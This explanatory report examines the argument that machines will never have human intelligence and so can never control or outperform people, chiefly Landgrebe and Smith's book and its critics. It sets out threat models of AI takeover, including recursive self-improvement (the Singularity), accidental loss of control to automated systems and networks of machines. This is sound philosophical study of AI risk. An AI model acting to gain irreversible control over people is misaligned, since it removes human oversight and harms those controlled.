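# "Machines will never have human intelligence, so they cannot control or outperform us": the argument and its weak points

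## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

According to one argument, people need not worry about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), because no machine will ever have human intelligence and so none can outperform or control them. Philosophers, computer scientists and journalists have put forward versions of this argument over many decades. In the fullest version, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first edition 2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they tell readers who fear an AI dictatorship to relax.

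The claim starts from the premise that no machine will ever have human intelligence, which this report calls the impossibility premise. It concludes that machines cannot outperform or control people. Because the premise is about what machines can be and the conclusion is about what they can do, the argument also needs a second premise, that only something with human intelligence could outperform or control people. This report calls that the necessity premise.

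Popular writers tend to merge the halves. McDiarmid (2023), in *AI Could Take Us Over, But Not In the Way You Might Expect*, describes a point at which machine intelligence "exceeds human intelligence and begins to rule humanity", and assures readers that it will not happen. McDiarmid treats exceeding people and ruling them as a single event, although a machine might conceivably do either without the other.

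### Two senses of "intelligence"

Whether a machine is intelligent depends on what the word means. It can mean human intelligence, the mind as people have it, with understanding, consciousness and purposes of its own. Understanding here means grasping what words, situations or rules mean, as opposed to producing the right outputs. Intelligence can also mean capability, which is what a system can get done, judged by its results regardless of what goes on inside it. A satellite navigation device has no human intelligence, but it is more capable than most drivers at finding a quick route across an unfamiliar city, because it does so more reliably.

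What the claim says depends on the meaning of "intelligence". If it means capability, the first half predicts that machines will never match people's results. The second half then adds very little, because a machine that never matches those results never outperforms people either. The claim therefore depends on the prediction, which anyone can check against what machines do. If "intelligence" means a human kind of mind, with an inner life, many people who fear AI could accept the first half, since a machine without an inner life might still get results. But the second half then needs its own argument. Someone who switches meanings midway uses the second meaning to make the first half plausible, then draws a reassuring conclusion that follows only under the first meaning.

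Such a change is easy to miss, because people who argue about AI often leave their definitions unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. About 40% of the definitional premises went unstated, compared with roughly a third of the causal premises and fewer than 10% of the factual ones. The study covers only one podcast, and the models had to infer the unstated premises, though two human coders checked the reconstructed arguments for thirty speakers. Guests on opposing sides of the existential risk debate differed mainly over causes and forecasts, so agreeing on a definition of intelligence would probably not end the dispute. The necessity premise is itself a causal belief about what it takes to control people.

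### AGI, Singularity, outperform and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that equals or exceeds people across the whole range of problems they deal with. Authors differ on whether it must also have a mind. Landgrebe and Smith describe the advocates of AGI as hoping for a computer with consciousness, feelings, a will and moral thinking. Their own definition is looser. They count as an AGI any AI whose intelligence is equal to or greater than that of people, or which copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The "or" matters, because a machine could meet the condition about coping, as they word it, by results alone. (They deny that any machine ever will.)

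Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set off much of the public debate, takes no position on whether a superintelligent machine would feel anything. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, quotes him as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

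The Singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve themselves beyond human control. According to Landgrebe and Smith, Vernor Vinge first applied the term to AI in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil made it popular in 2005. They define it as the point after which the development of AI becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. The publisher's description of Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* uses a wider definition, which requires only that intelligent machines, biologically enhanced minds, or both overtake ordinary humans. A person can therefore deny the Singularity in Landgrebe and Smith's sense and still expect machines to overtake people, or expect people to lose control to machines that never improve themselves.

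Outperforming people means getting better results than they do at a stated task or range of tasks. The task has to be named because no one in this debate holds that machines do worse than people at everything. Landgrebe and Smith call the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program at the board game Go a stunning achievement, and they grant that machine learning can produce programs that outperform humans in confined settings with fixed rules. They deny that machines can do this in the open world in which people live.

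To control people is to determine what happens to them in ways they cannot in practice reverse, whether or not anyone intends it. This definition is broader than the usual picture of a ruler with a will, such as the "immortal dictator" that the entrepreneur Elon Musk has warned of. It is broader because, if control required a will, a machine without one could not control people by definition, even though it could still put them in a situation they could not undo.

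### The proponents

The oldest text in this tradition is a set of notes that Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Later writers turned the remark into a premise about safety, but Lovelace drew no such conclusion. She also expected the engine to beat people at some things, such as the long astronomical calculations in which human computers had reached conflicting results.

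*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a popular view that machines can produce only what people have put into them and must therefore remain under human control. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought this view wrong and dangerous. Four months later Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist known for a checkers program that learned from experience, answered him in the same journal. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions come from its programmer.

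Samuel (1981), looking back at one of Wiener's earlier papers, expected computers to take over many tasks that people had considered their own, and saw the gap between brain and computer narrowing. He still agreed with Wiener's earlier opinion that the danger from machines did not come from any independent will. So he held the part of the claim about control but accepted that machines could outperform people at particular tasks.

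John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, drew the same conclusion about control in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. His review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", dismissed the idea that superintelligent computers might rise up on their own and kill people. Searle argued that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" because they are not conscious. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) responds specifically to that quoted passage.

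The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop accepts only part of the argument. Bishop (2015), in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, responds to the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that machines might replicate themselves, grow smarter at an increasing rate and outwit humanity. Bishop thinks that computers will never reproduce the whole of the human mind and that Hawking worries too much about a singularity, but he agrees that the widespread use of autonomous machines is an existential danger. In an essay that the blog Afflictor excerpts, he calls the shortfall a "humanity-gap" and infers that a person working with an AI will remain more powerful than the same AI working alone. This inference does not cover people working without an AI.

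Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, fully accept both halves of the claim. They base the premise that machines will never have human intelligence on the mathematics of complex systems such as the brain. The University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) contrasts their position, "not by 2025, not ever", with Musk's prediction that AI would surpass people within five years. It adds that, in their view, machines cannot have a will, and engineers cannot build a machine that rivals even a crow's cognitive performance.

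The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) is revised and expanded but keeps the same core argument. In an endorsement of that edition, the philosopher Robert Hanna calls the book "formally airtight" and writes that AI "cannot, even in principle, be intelligent" in the sense in which rational human animals are. He concludes that the ethics of AI is really the ethics of how humans use it. Hanna is more careful than most because he specifies that he means intelligence in the human sense. His claim about intelligence, taken alone, is therefore compatible with a very capable machine.

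### Neighbouring claims

Several other doubts about AI sound much like this claim, but a person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists dozens of objections to worrying about AI, with separate entries for the claims that superintelligence is too far away, that it is impossible, that AI cannot be conscious and that AI can be just a tool. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likewise treat "not for a long time" and "impossible" as different kinds of scepticism. Both surveys are openly hostile to the sceptics, but their categories do not depend on that hostility.

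The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human-level AI is far off. In a 2014 blog post, which MIRI quotes and criticises, he wrote that alarm about AI came from failing to distinguish real advances in one part of the field from the immense difficulty of building "sentient volitional intelligence". He did not think more computing power alone would close the gap. He compared the problem to flight, where people had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers worked out how to make one land on a branch, as birds do. With spectacular luck, he thought, the following thirty years might bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard", and robots with such AI would be useful tools.

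Brooks justified his calm by citing a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which had found that experts were no better than amateurs at forecasting it. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote that review, objected that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody has grounds to be confident that it is far off. This is a good objection to Brooks, but it doesn't apply to Landgrebe and Smith, who offer no date and claim to have found an obstacle that no amount of time will remove.

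A different doubt is that present systems are overrated. In a 2021 book that Landgrebe and Smith discuss with sympathy, the writer Erik Larson argues that successes at narrow tasks bring general intelligence no closer and that nobody has any idea how to build it. He takes no position on whether anyone ever will. Smith made a similar criticism in 2022, when he told the University at Buffalo that the errors of the text generator GPT-3 made its convincing outputs look like "clever parlor tricks". Such a judgment applies only to the system being judged and has to be made again for its successors. Landgrebe and Smith do not rest their case on it. They say that earlier sceptics had shown only why the Singularity might not happen, and they aim to show that it never will.

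Finally, some people expect AI to remain a tool under its users' control. This is a prediction about engineering and institutions, and people can make it while believing that machines will one day be as intelligent as any human. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to holding both views. According to Landgrebe and Smith, he is ready to accept that engineers might build something like intelligence, but he separates intelligence from motivation and describes AI as a technology that people constantly adjust "for efficacy and safety". His reassurance therefore depends on people continuing to make those adjustments, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's would hold even if people were careless, at least about a machine takeover.

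### Why the claim matters

This permanence gives the claim its practical importance. If Brooks is right, worry about losing control of AI is premature, and each advance is a reason to look at the question again. There may even be reason to start work long in advance, since, as MIRI points out, learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI were 250 years away. That argument fails if there is a sound proof that machines can never have human intelligence and so can never control us. Worry about losing control is then permanently misplaced, research on preventing it has no purpose, and a good part of the money now going into general AI is, as Landgrebe and Smith put it, "money down the drain". A mistaken proof would also be more dangerous than a mistaken forecast, because people who believe they have a proof have no reason to keep watching for evidence that they are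 wrong. Even if the mathematics is right and machines can never have human intelligence, the reassurance is false if they can control or outperform people without it.

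## How does the argument get from "no human intelligence" to "no control"?

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No machine will ever have human intelligence (the impossibility premise).
2. Only something with human intelligence could control or outperform people (the necessity premise).
3. Therefore no machine can ever control or outperform people.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If a machine controlled people, it would have human intelligence according to the necessity premise and lack it according to the impossibility premise. That is a contradiction, so no such machine could exist if both premises are true. The same reasoning applies to a machine that outperforms people. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one premise.

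### Leaving out the necessity premise

The necessity premise, that machines could control people only if there were an AGI, is easy to leave out. The argument then becomes that AGI would bring machine control of people, and there will never be an AGI, so machines will never control people. This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. "If P, then Q" can be true even if P is false and Q comes about in some other way.

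A homeowner might reason that a burglar with a key could get into the house, that no burglar will ever have a key, and that therefore no burglar can get in. Both premises could be true, and a burglar could still climb through a window. The reasoning would be valid if the first premise were that *only* a burglar with a key could get in. That is a much stronger claim, and the homeowner would have to check the windows before accepting it.

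The fallacy is tempting here because the "if" statement usually comes from the people the sceptic is answering. Musk's forecast, as the University at Buffalo reported it, is that AI will first surpass people and then rule them. A proof that AI will never surpass people would refute that forecast, but it would not rule out a loss of control that happened in some other way.

### Landgrebe and Smith's chain of steps

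In the foreword and first chapter of their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith set out their reasoning in twelve steps. In paraphrase:

- A1: An AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people. (They take this from their definition of AGI.)
- A2: The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- B1: Emulating a system's behaviour takes a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
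- B2: Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3: The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
- B4: So nobody can emulate them in software.
- C: So AGI is impossible.
- D1: A Singularity would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
- D2: At least at first, such an AI would need people's help to reach a series of highly complex goals, and so would have to communicate with them persuasively.
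- D3: Only an AGI could succeed in reaching such goals.
- D4: So a Singularity would require an AGI.
- E: So the Singularity is impossible.

Critics dispute B1 to B3, but the structure of the chain avoids denying the antecedent, because D3 includes the "only" that the inference needs. D3, Landgrebe and Smith's version of the necessity premise, is narrower than the general version because it covers only the goals described in D2, which a machine would pursue by winning people's cooperation. D3 does not rule out a machine gaining control without persuading anyone, or a system short of AGI persuading people well enough to gain it, and whether either could happen is a question of fact.

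The start of the chain relies on a smaller necessity premise. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI contains an "or", so a machine can qualify either by its intelligence or by how well it copes. If it qualifies by its intelligence, A1 follows at once. If it only copes as well as people do, A1 follows only if coping that well takes comparable intelligence. That claim is trivial if "intelligence" means coping. If "intelligence" means having a human kind of mind, the claim is the necessity premise again, applied to a whole range of tasks.

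A2 is also an "only" claim, about how to build an AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, compares this to arguing that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith do consider other strategies later in the book, and reject them.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, thinks that E follows trivially from C. This is true if the Singularity is the point at which an AGI exceeds human intelligence, as he defines it. But E doesn't follow from C alone on Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, because the development of AI might conceivably run out of control without any AGI. They use D1 to D4 to rule that out. Their case against the Singularity therefore relies more heavily on D2 and D3 than Rapaport's summary suggests.

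### From "no Singularity" to "no control"

The chain ends with the Singularity, but the book's title is about ruling the world. To connect the two, the argument needs a further premise, that machines could control people only by way of a Singularity. Landgrebe and Smith do not include this premise among their numbered steps. In their foreword, they go straight from the impossibility of machines as intelligent as people to "Relax. Machines will not rule the world." The omission is understandable, because they were answering writers such as Kurzweil and Bostrom, who had described a takeover by superintelligent machines. A separate claim on the book's cover is that no AI system could "will" a takeover. That would close the gap if every takeover required a will, but this is another assumption about what a takeover requires.

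Two of the book's critics have noticed the gap. An anonymous reader, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), condenses the argument into four lines. The last is that computers cannot produce AGI, and none mentions ruling the world. The reviewer objects that nobody needs AGI to create "new decision loops that outpace human capabilities", but describes such objections as aimed more at the book's title and mood than at its text. Landgrebe and Smith expect conversation software to miss puns and to answer urgent cries for help with routine questions, and Rapaport remarks in passing that a machine with these failings might still rule the world.

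Even a proof that AGI is impossible might not rule out every AI disaster. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the ways AI might cause human extinction into two groups. In the first, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests, which typically assumes AGI or something beyond it. The second consists of accidents and deliberate misuse, which do not depend on AGI. They cite a drug-design AI that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

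This example is a weaker objection to the argument than it might seem, because extinction is not the same as control, and a person who designs a poison with an AI is using a tool to harm people. Landgrebe and Smith never deny that this can happen. Accidents are harder for them to dismiss, because control does not require anyone to intend it. An automated system could gain control by accident, without AGI.

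### Does "intelligence" keep the same meaning?

The argument would be invalid if the meaning of "intelligence" switched between the two senses partway through. This fallacy is called equivocation. One way to test for it is to keep the word's meaning fixed and check how well each premise is supported.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | "No machine will ever have it" | "Only something with it could control or outperform people" |
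|---|---|---|
| A human mind, with understanding, consciousness and purposes | Best support: there are direct arguments that computers lack these things | Least support: a machine might get results without a mind |
| Capability across the range of human problems | Least support: a prediction about results, which each new system can test | Best support: nearly true by definition for outperforming people in general |
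| A mind in the impossibility premise, capability in the necessity premise | Good support | Good support, but the conclusion no longer follows |

Landgrebe and Smith take one argument about the mind from Searle. A dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, and without observers it would be just a piece of paper. In the same way, they argue, people attribute thinking to a computer, and without observers only its physical processes would remain. If this is right, those processes would still produce the same outputs and steer whatever equipment is connected to the computer. The argument therefore supports the impossibility premise about minds but not the necessity premise.

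If "intelligence" means capability, the necessity premise looks much more plausible, though still not certain. A machine that outperforms people across the whole range of human problems must be at least as capable as they are there. But a machine might need only some human capabilities to control people, just as AlphaGo needed only one to beat them at Go.

Landgrebe and Smith mostly avoid equivocating on "intelligence". They require an AGI to be useful, which is a test of its results. They also recognize that a machine without consciousness might still emulate it, and they treat the limits of such emulation as one of their main questions. Since they are arguing about capability, they have to defend the harder version of the impossibility premise, that no machine will ever match people's results. Searle, in his 2014 review of Bostrom, relied instead on the absence of consciousness, so he needed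 a separate reason to think that an unconscious machine could not cause a disaster. Arguments that AI is dangerous can also equivocate, if they use "intelligence" for a skill in one place and for something like a person in another.

### Chalmers's restatement without the word

Another way to prevent equivocation is to stop using the word "intelligence", as the philosopher David Chalmers did in 2010 with the argument for the Singularity. In the usual form of that argument, people will build a machine as intelligent as themselves, better versions of the same method will yield a more intelligent machine, and that machine will design a still more intelligent one. Some critics reply that there is no single thing called intelligence that could keep growing.

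Chalmers therefore replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating other systems with G. H is a capacity people care about that rises if G rises far enough. He suggested programming ability as an example of G and some specific reasoning ability as an example of H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, each generation of systems can create another with still more. Unless something interferes, both G and H end up far above human levels.

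Suppose people are generation 0 and the first machine has δ times their G, where δ is greater than 1. Each generation can then create a successor with at least δ times its own G, so generation *n* has at least δⁿ times as much G as people. If each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

Chalmers also described how the process could fail. Each gain might be smaller than the last. If the gains started at 10% and kept halving, G would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. G might also grow without improving the abilities that matter, such as the ability to wage war. Or people or machines might decide not to build the next generation, which Chalmers considered the most likely obstacle. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the assumption of rapid self-improvement lacks adequate support and that Chalmers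 and Bostrom have not overcome the reasons to doubt it.

None of these obstacles depends on whether the machine has a mind, so objecting that it wouldn't really be intelligent does not answer Chalmers's version of the argument. A sceptic has to name a capacity that machines will lack and explain why they could not gain control without it. D3 in Landgrebe and Smith's chain needs the same support. They do name a capacity, the mastery of language, which they regard as both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

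### Other shifts to watch for

The argument can also conclude that machines will never exceed people because they will never equal them. Rapaport reconstructs Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning in this way. The inference would hold if intelligence were a single scale, like height, but a machine can exceed people at some tasks while never equalling them at others. Chalmers used the label "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and Shanahan (2012) borrows it but relies less on the idea of a scale. Rapaport asks whether a machine would have to surpass the best musician, the best politician and the best judge. To control people, a machine might need to surpass them at only a few things, and its opponents would mostly be ordinary people rather than the best in each field.

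A second shift is from one machine to many. Even if no single machine could control people, a large number of machines connected to each other and to human institutions might. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer describes a growing layer of opaque software through which people conduct their affairs, and quotes Winston Churchill's complaint in 1925 that newspapers were doing "an immense amount of thinking" for the average person. Churchill's example shows influence rather than irreversible control. But Landgrebe and Smith describe human societies as complex systems made up of complex systems, whose behaviour nobody can model mathematically, so they can hardly infer what a society full of machines will do from the limits of each machine.

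The argument can also move from "not by current methods" to "never". Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what mathematics rules out, and they say they mainly mean the last. Their model is the halting problem, which is to decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. He separates an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method could exist. In his view, they assert the logical claim but support it with evidence for the epistemic one, as when they write of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. Smith told the University at Buffalo that overcoming the barriers would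 take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added: "We are not holding our breath." That is a reason to think success very unlikely, but not impossible.

### How much confidence the argument can provide

People who find both premises plausible can easily overestimate how strongly those premises support the conclusion. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the impossibility premise and, assuming it is true, 70% sure of the necessity premise. The probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the argument alone justifies only 63% confidence in its conclusion.

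The 63% is a minimum, because the conclusion may be true even in the remaining 37% of cases, where at least one premise is false. Self-improvement might stall, as Thorstad would expect, or good engineering might keep very capable machines under human control. If the reader gives the conclusion an even chance in these cases, its total probability is 0.63 + (0.37 × 0.5), or about 82%. The 37% is therefore not the probability that machines will take control. But the argument alone cannot justify being 95% sure of the conclusion. For that, the reader would also need to be about 86% confident, for reasons outside the argument, that the conclusion holds when a premise is false.

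The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the argument depends on the necessity premise. If someone proved the impossibility premise and the reader's confidence in the necessity premise stayed at 70%, the floor would rise only from 63% to 70%.

They also show the effect of equivocation. A reader who takes "intelligence" to mean a human mind might give the impossibility premise 95% and the necessity premise 40%, which makes the floor 38%. If the same reader takes it to mean capability, the figures might be 30% and 95%, which makes the floor about 29%. A reader who unknowingly combines the two 95% figures gets about 90%, which no valid argument supports.

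A reader's confidence falls in the same way over a longer chain of assumptions. Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs seven besides the definition in A1, and the unstated step from the Singularity to control is an eighth. A reader who was 95% sure of each, given the ones before it, would be about 66% sure of all eight. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer warns against "stringing too many propositions together" when the evidence for them varies. But a critic can make almost any argument look weak by cutting it into enough pieces, and a reader who accepts the theory of complex systems may be nearly certain of several steps at once.

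### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Even a reader who finds nothing wrong with any step has to allow for mistakes that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

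P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, and that the chance its argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is flawed are each one in a thousand. The risk is then slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the report's estimate is zero, the first term is zero but the second remains.

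In Landgrebe and Smith's case, X is machines one day controlling people. The reader who is 63% sure of the two premises gives a 37% chance that the argument is unsound. If machine control has a 10% chance in that case, its overall probability is 3.7%. A reader who finds no flaw will get a much smaller number, but not zero. As a guide to how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that the leading ones receive. This is a very rough guide, because retractions miss many errors and a book of philosophy and mathematics is a different kind of work. With a 1% chance of a flaw, and again a 10% chance of machine control if there is one, the overall probability is 0.1%.

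Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One paper needed about thirty steps to conclude that a collider at Brookhaven had a chance of less than two in a billion per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. An error rate of only one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far larger than the risk the paper was estimating. Two other researchers found a real gap in the safety argument after the collider had run for five years. Their correction still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flawed argument had reached the right conclusion.

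Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a closer parallel to an argument from the limits of known mathematics. Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His result was far too low because physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. A new kind of mathematical model might undermine B2 in a similar way, and checking Landgrebe and Smith's steps against existing mathematics could not rule this out.

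One objection is that this reasoning would make everything look dangerous, since no proof of safety is perfect. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are, in any case, far from tiny. It accepts that these probabilities are imprecise and come from experts' qualitative judgments, but argues that people have to work with them when doing nothing is also a choice.

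The chance of a hidden flaw also matters less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. The study argued first that any such black holes would quickly evaporate, then that stable ones probably could not shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to cause a disaster, and finally that the survival of very dense stars rules out the remaining dangerous cases. Someone who believes that machines will never control people could combine arguments in the same way. If the reader who started at 63% had a separate argument that was 80% likely to hold even where Landgrebe and Smith's failed, the floor would rise to about 93%. Thorstad's doubts about growth could form part of such an argument, but only against machines that gain control by rapidly improving themselves.

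## Is a human-level machine mathematically impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a human-level machine is impossible because engineers would need a predictive mathematical model of the brain to emulate it, and nobody can make such a model of a system that complex. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict how it will behave.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between describing, explaining and predicting. Anyone can describe in plain English how a parrot forages. Explaining its behaviour is harder, and predicting it requires a causal model, which has to be mathematical. Biologists seldom have such models, because so many causes act on a living thing at once. For the brain, they cite the standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, which summarises about a century of research in 1,696 pages and contains almost no mathematics.

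### The seven features of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith call the opposite of a complex system a "logic system", such as a toaster or a car radio, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and the laws of physics. Complex systems differ from logic systems in seven ways. Most of the examples below come from their essay *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, which argues against the writer Sam Harris's warnings about superintelligence.

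- Changing elements: the system keeps gaining new parts and new kinds of part. A language does this whenever someone coins a word.
- Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part's role can change. Each protein in a cell has its own job, whereas mass and velocity are all that anyone needs to know about colliding billiard balls.
- Overlay of forces: several forces act at once and may affect each other, as when a party guest on a diet is offered a chocolate éclair.
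- Non-ergodic behaviour: averages over all the states a system could be in do not show how it will behave over time. Gas in a sealed container is ergodic, because each molecule eventually spends half its time in each half of the container. The states of a living body are not evenly visited in this way.
- Drivenness: energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles into equilibrium. Plants live on sunlight, and animals live on plants.
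- Context-dependence: the system's behaviour depends on its surroundings, and the boundary between the two keeps shifting. People behave differently at a funeral and at a football match, while gravity acts on the Moon in the same way all the time.
- Chaos: tiny differences at the start grow into large differences later, as they do in the weather.

A bet shows why non-ergodic systems are hard to predict. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. Averaged over a large crowd of gamblers, the money grows by 5% per toss. But a gambler who gets one head and one tail has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, so someone with ordinary luck loses about 10% every two tosses. The crowd's average is correct but misleading as a prediction for a single gambler.

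Chaos limits forecasts even when scientists know the equations. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in measuring today's weather doubles every day. After *t* days the error is:

error(*t*) = error(0) × 2ᵗ

Instruments ten times as accurate would then extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate by about ten days. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the measurements needed in the brain are orders of magnitude finer than any instrument's margin of error.

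Landgrebe and Smith have since written that even one of the seven features makes a system complex. Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal, uses the stricter label "fully complex" in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* for a system that has all seven. Simon is not sure the brain qualifies, because it is debatable how much chaos a healthy brain contains.

### What kind of model, and what kind of impossibility?

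Scientists have models of weather, markets and parts of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith rule out a specific kind of model, one that is "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024) quotes their definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* A synoptic model is one that people can use to engineer or emulate a system or one of its components. A model is adequate if what people build with it meets a stated set of requirements. It can be approximate, as long as its errors don't affect whether those requirements are met. A tide table that is off by ten minutes is adequate for a swimmer, though perhaps not for the pilot of a large ship.

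An AGI must cope with the human world about as well as people do, so Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no approximation could ever be good enough.

They give an example of each of their three kinds of impossibility. Controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output was technically impossible when they wrote, because nobody had the technology. For physical impossibility, they cite the scallop theorem, which says that a swimmer that only opens and closes, as a scallop does, makes no net progress in a very thick fluid. For mathematical impossibility, the kind they mainly claim for AGI, they cite the halting problem, which people could not solve even with better data, computers or brains.

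Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They think hoping that new mathematics will one day allow a model of the mind is as idle as hoping that new physics will allow perpetual motion. Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, two leading physicists who had tried to model complex systems, concluded that the necessary advance would never come. Two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov raised hopes of a theory of turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, but according to Landgrebe and Smith, researchers later gave up those hopes.

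### Is there a proof?

Rapaport rejects the comparison with perpetual motion machines, which would break well-established laws of physics. No established law or theorem forbids a working model of the mind.

The halting problem shows what a theorem ruling out human-level machines would look like. Suppose someone had a program, H, that could always tell whether any program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The proof covers every program that anyone could write, including programs in languages that nobody has invented yet.

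Rapaport finds no argument of this kind in the book, and he doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have even covered all the known types of model. For example, they list three types of computable logic, and he adds three more.

Their one short deductive argument is that any program combines a few basic operations, so any model that runs on a computer is a model of a logic system, even if someone uses it to approximate a complex system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. A computer can be a logic system and still run a model of something else, just as a flat map can represent a mountain.

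The argument also risks being circular. Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as systems that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions for technology. As Rapaport notes, this makes it true almost by definition that nobody can build predictive models of them. Whether the brain is complex in that sense remains an open question. The seven features do not settle it, because people can make good predictions about some systems that have at least one of them.

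Three or more bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, and no known formula gives their exact paths in general. Yet Simon points out that NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home, and has used another spacecraft to deflect an asteroid 160 metres across. Landgrebe and Smith class the solar system as a logic system. If they do so because approximations of it are good enough, they need to show, rather than assume, that approximations of the brain will always be too poor.

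Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thinks the book is perhaps the strongest argument yet against AGI. But in his review, Saba (2022) writes that "never" is a very long time and that the mind may require mathematics nobody has discovered yet. Rapaport adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, which their descendants later invented. He considers citing the doubts of Feynman and Heisenberg an appeal to authority.

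Landgrebe and Smith answered their critics in a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. NCOR Wiki's list of responses to the book, *WhyMachines*, includes ten contributions besides their reply, among them papers by Rapaport and Simon. Landgrebe and Smith insist that the obstacle comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They argue that mathematics describes regularities, so it cannot describe driven, non-ergodic systems whose range of possible states keeps changing. They suspect that this limit comes from the biology behind people's mathematical skills.

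This last point weakens their position. In the book, a mathematical impossibility did not depend on any shortcoming of human brains. If the obstacle is instead a fact about mathematicians' brains, the claim is empirical, and future people or their machines might not have the same limitation.

### Emulation and simulation

Even if nobody can emulate the brain, which means reproducing its inner workings step by step, an AGI might not need to. It might be enough to simulate the brain by reproducing what it does, by whatever means.

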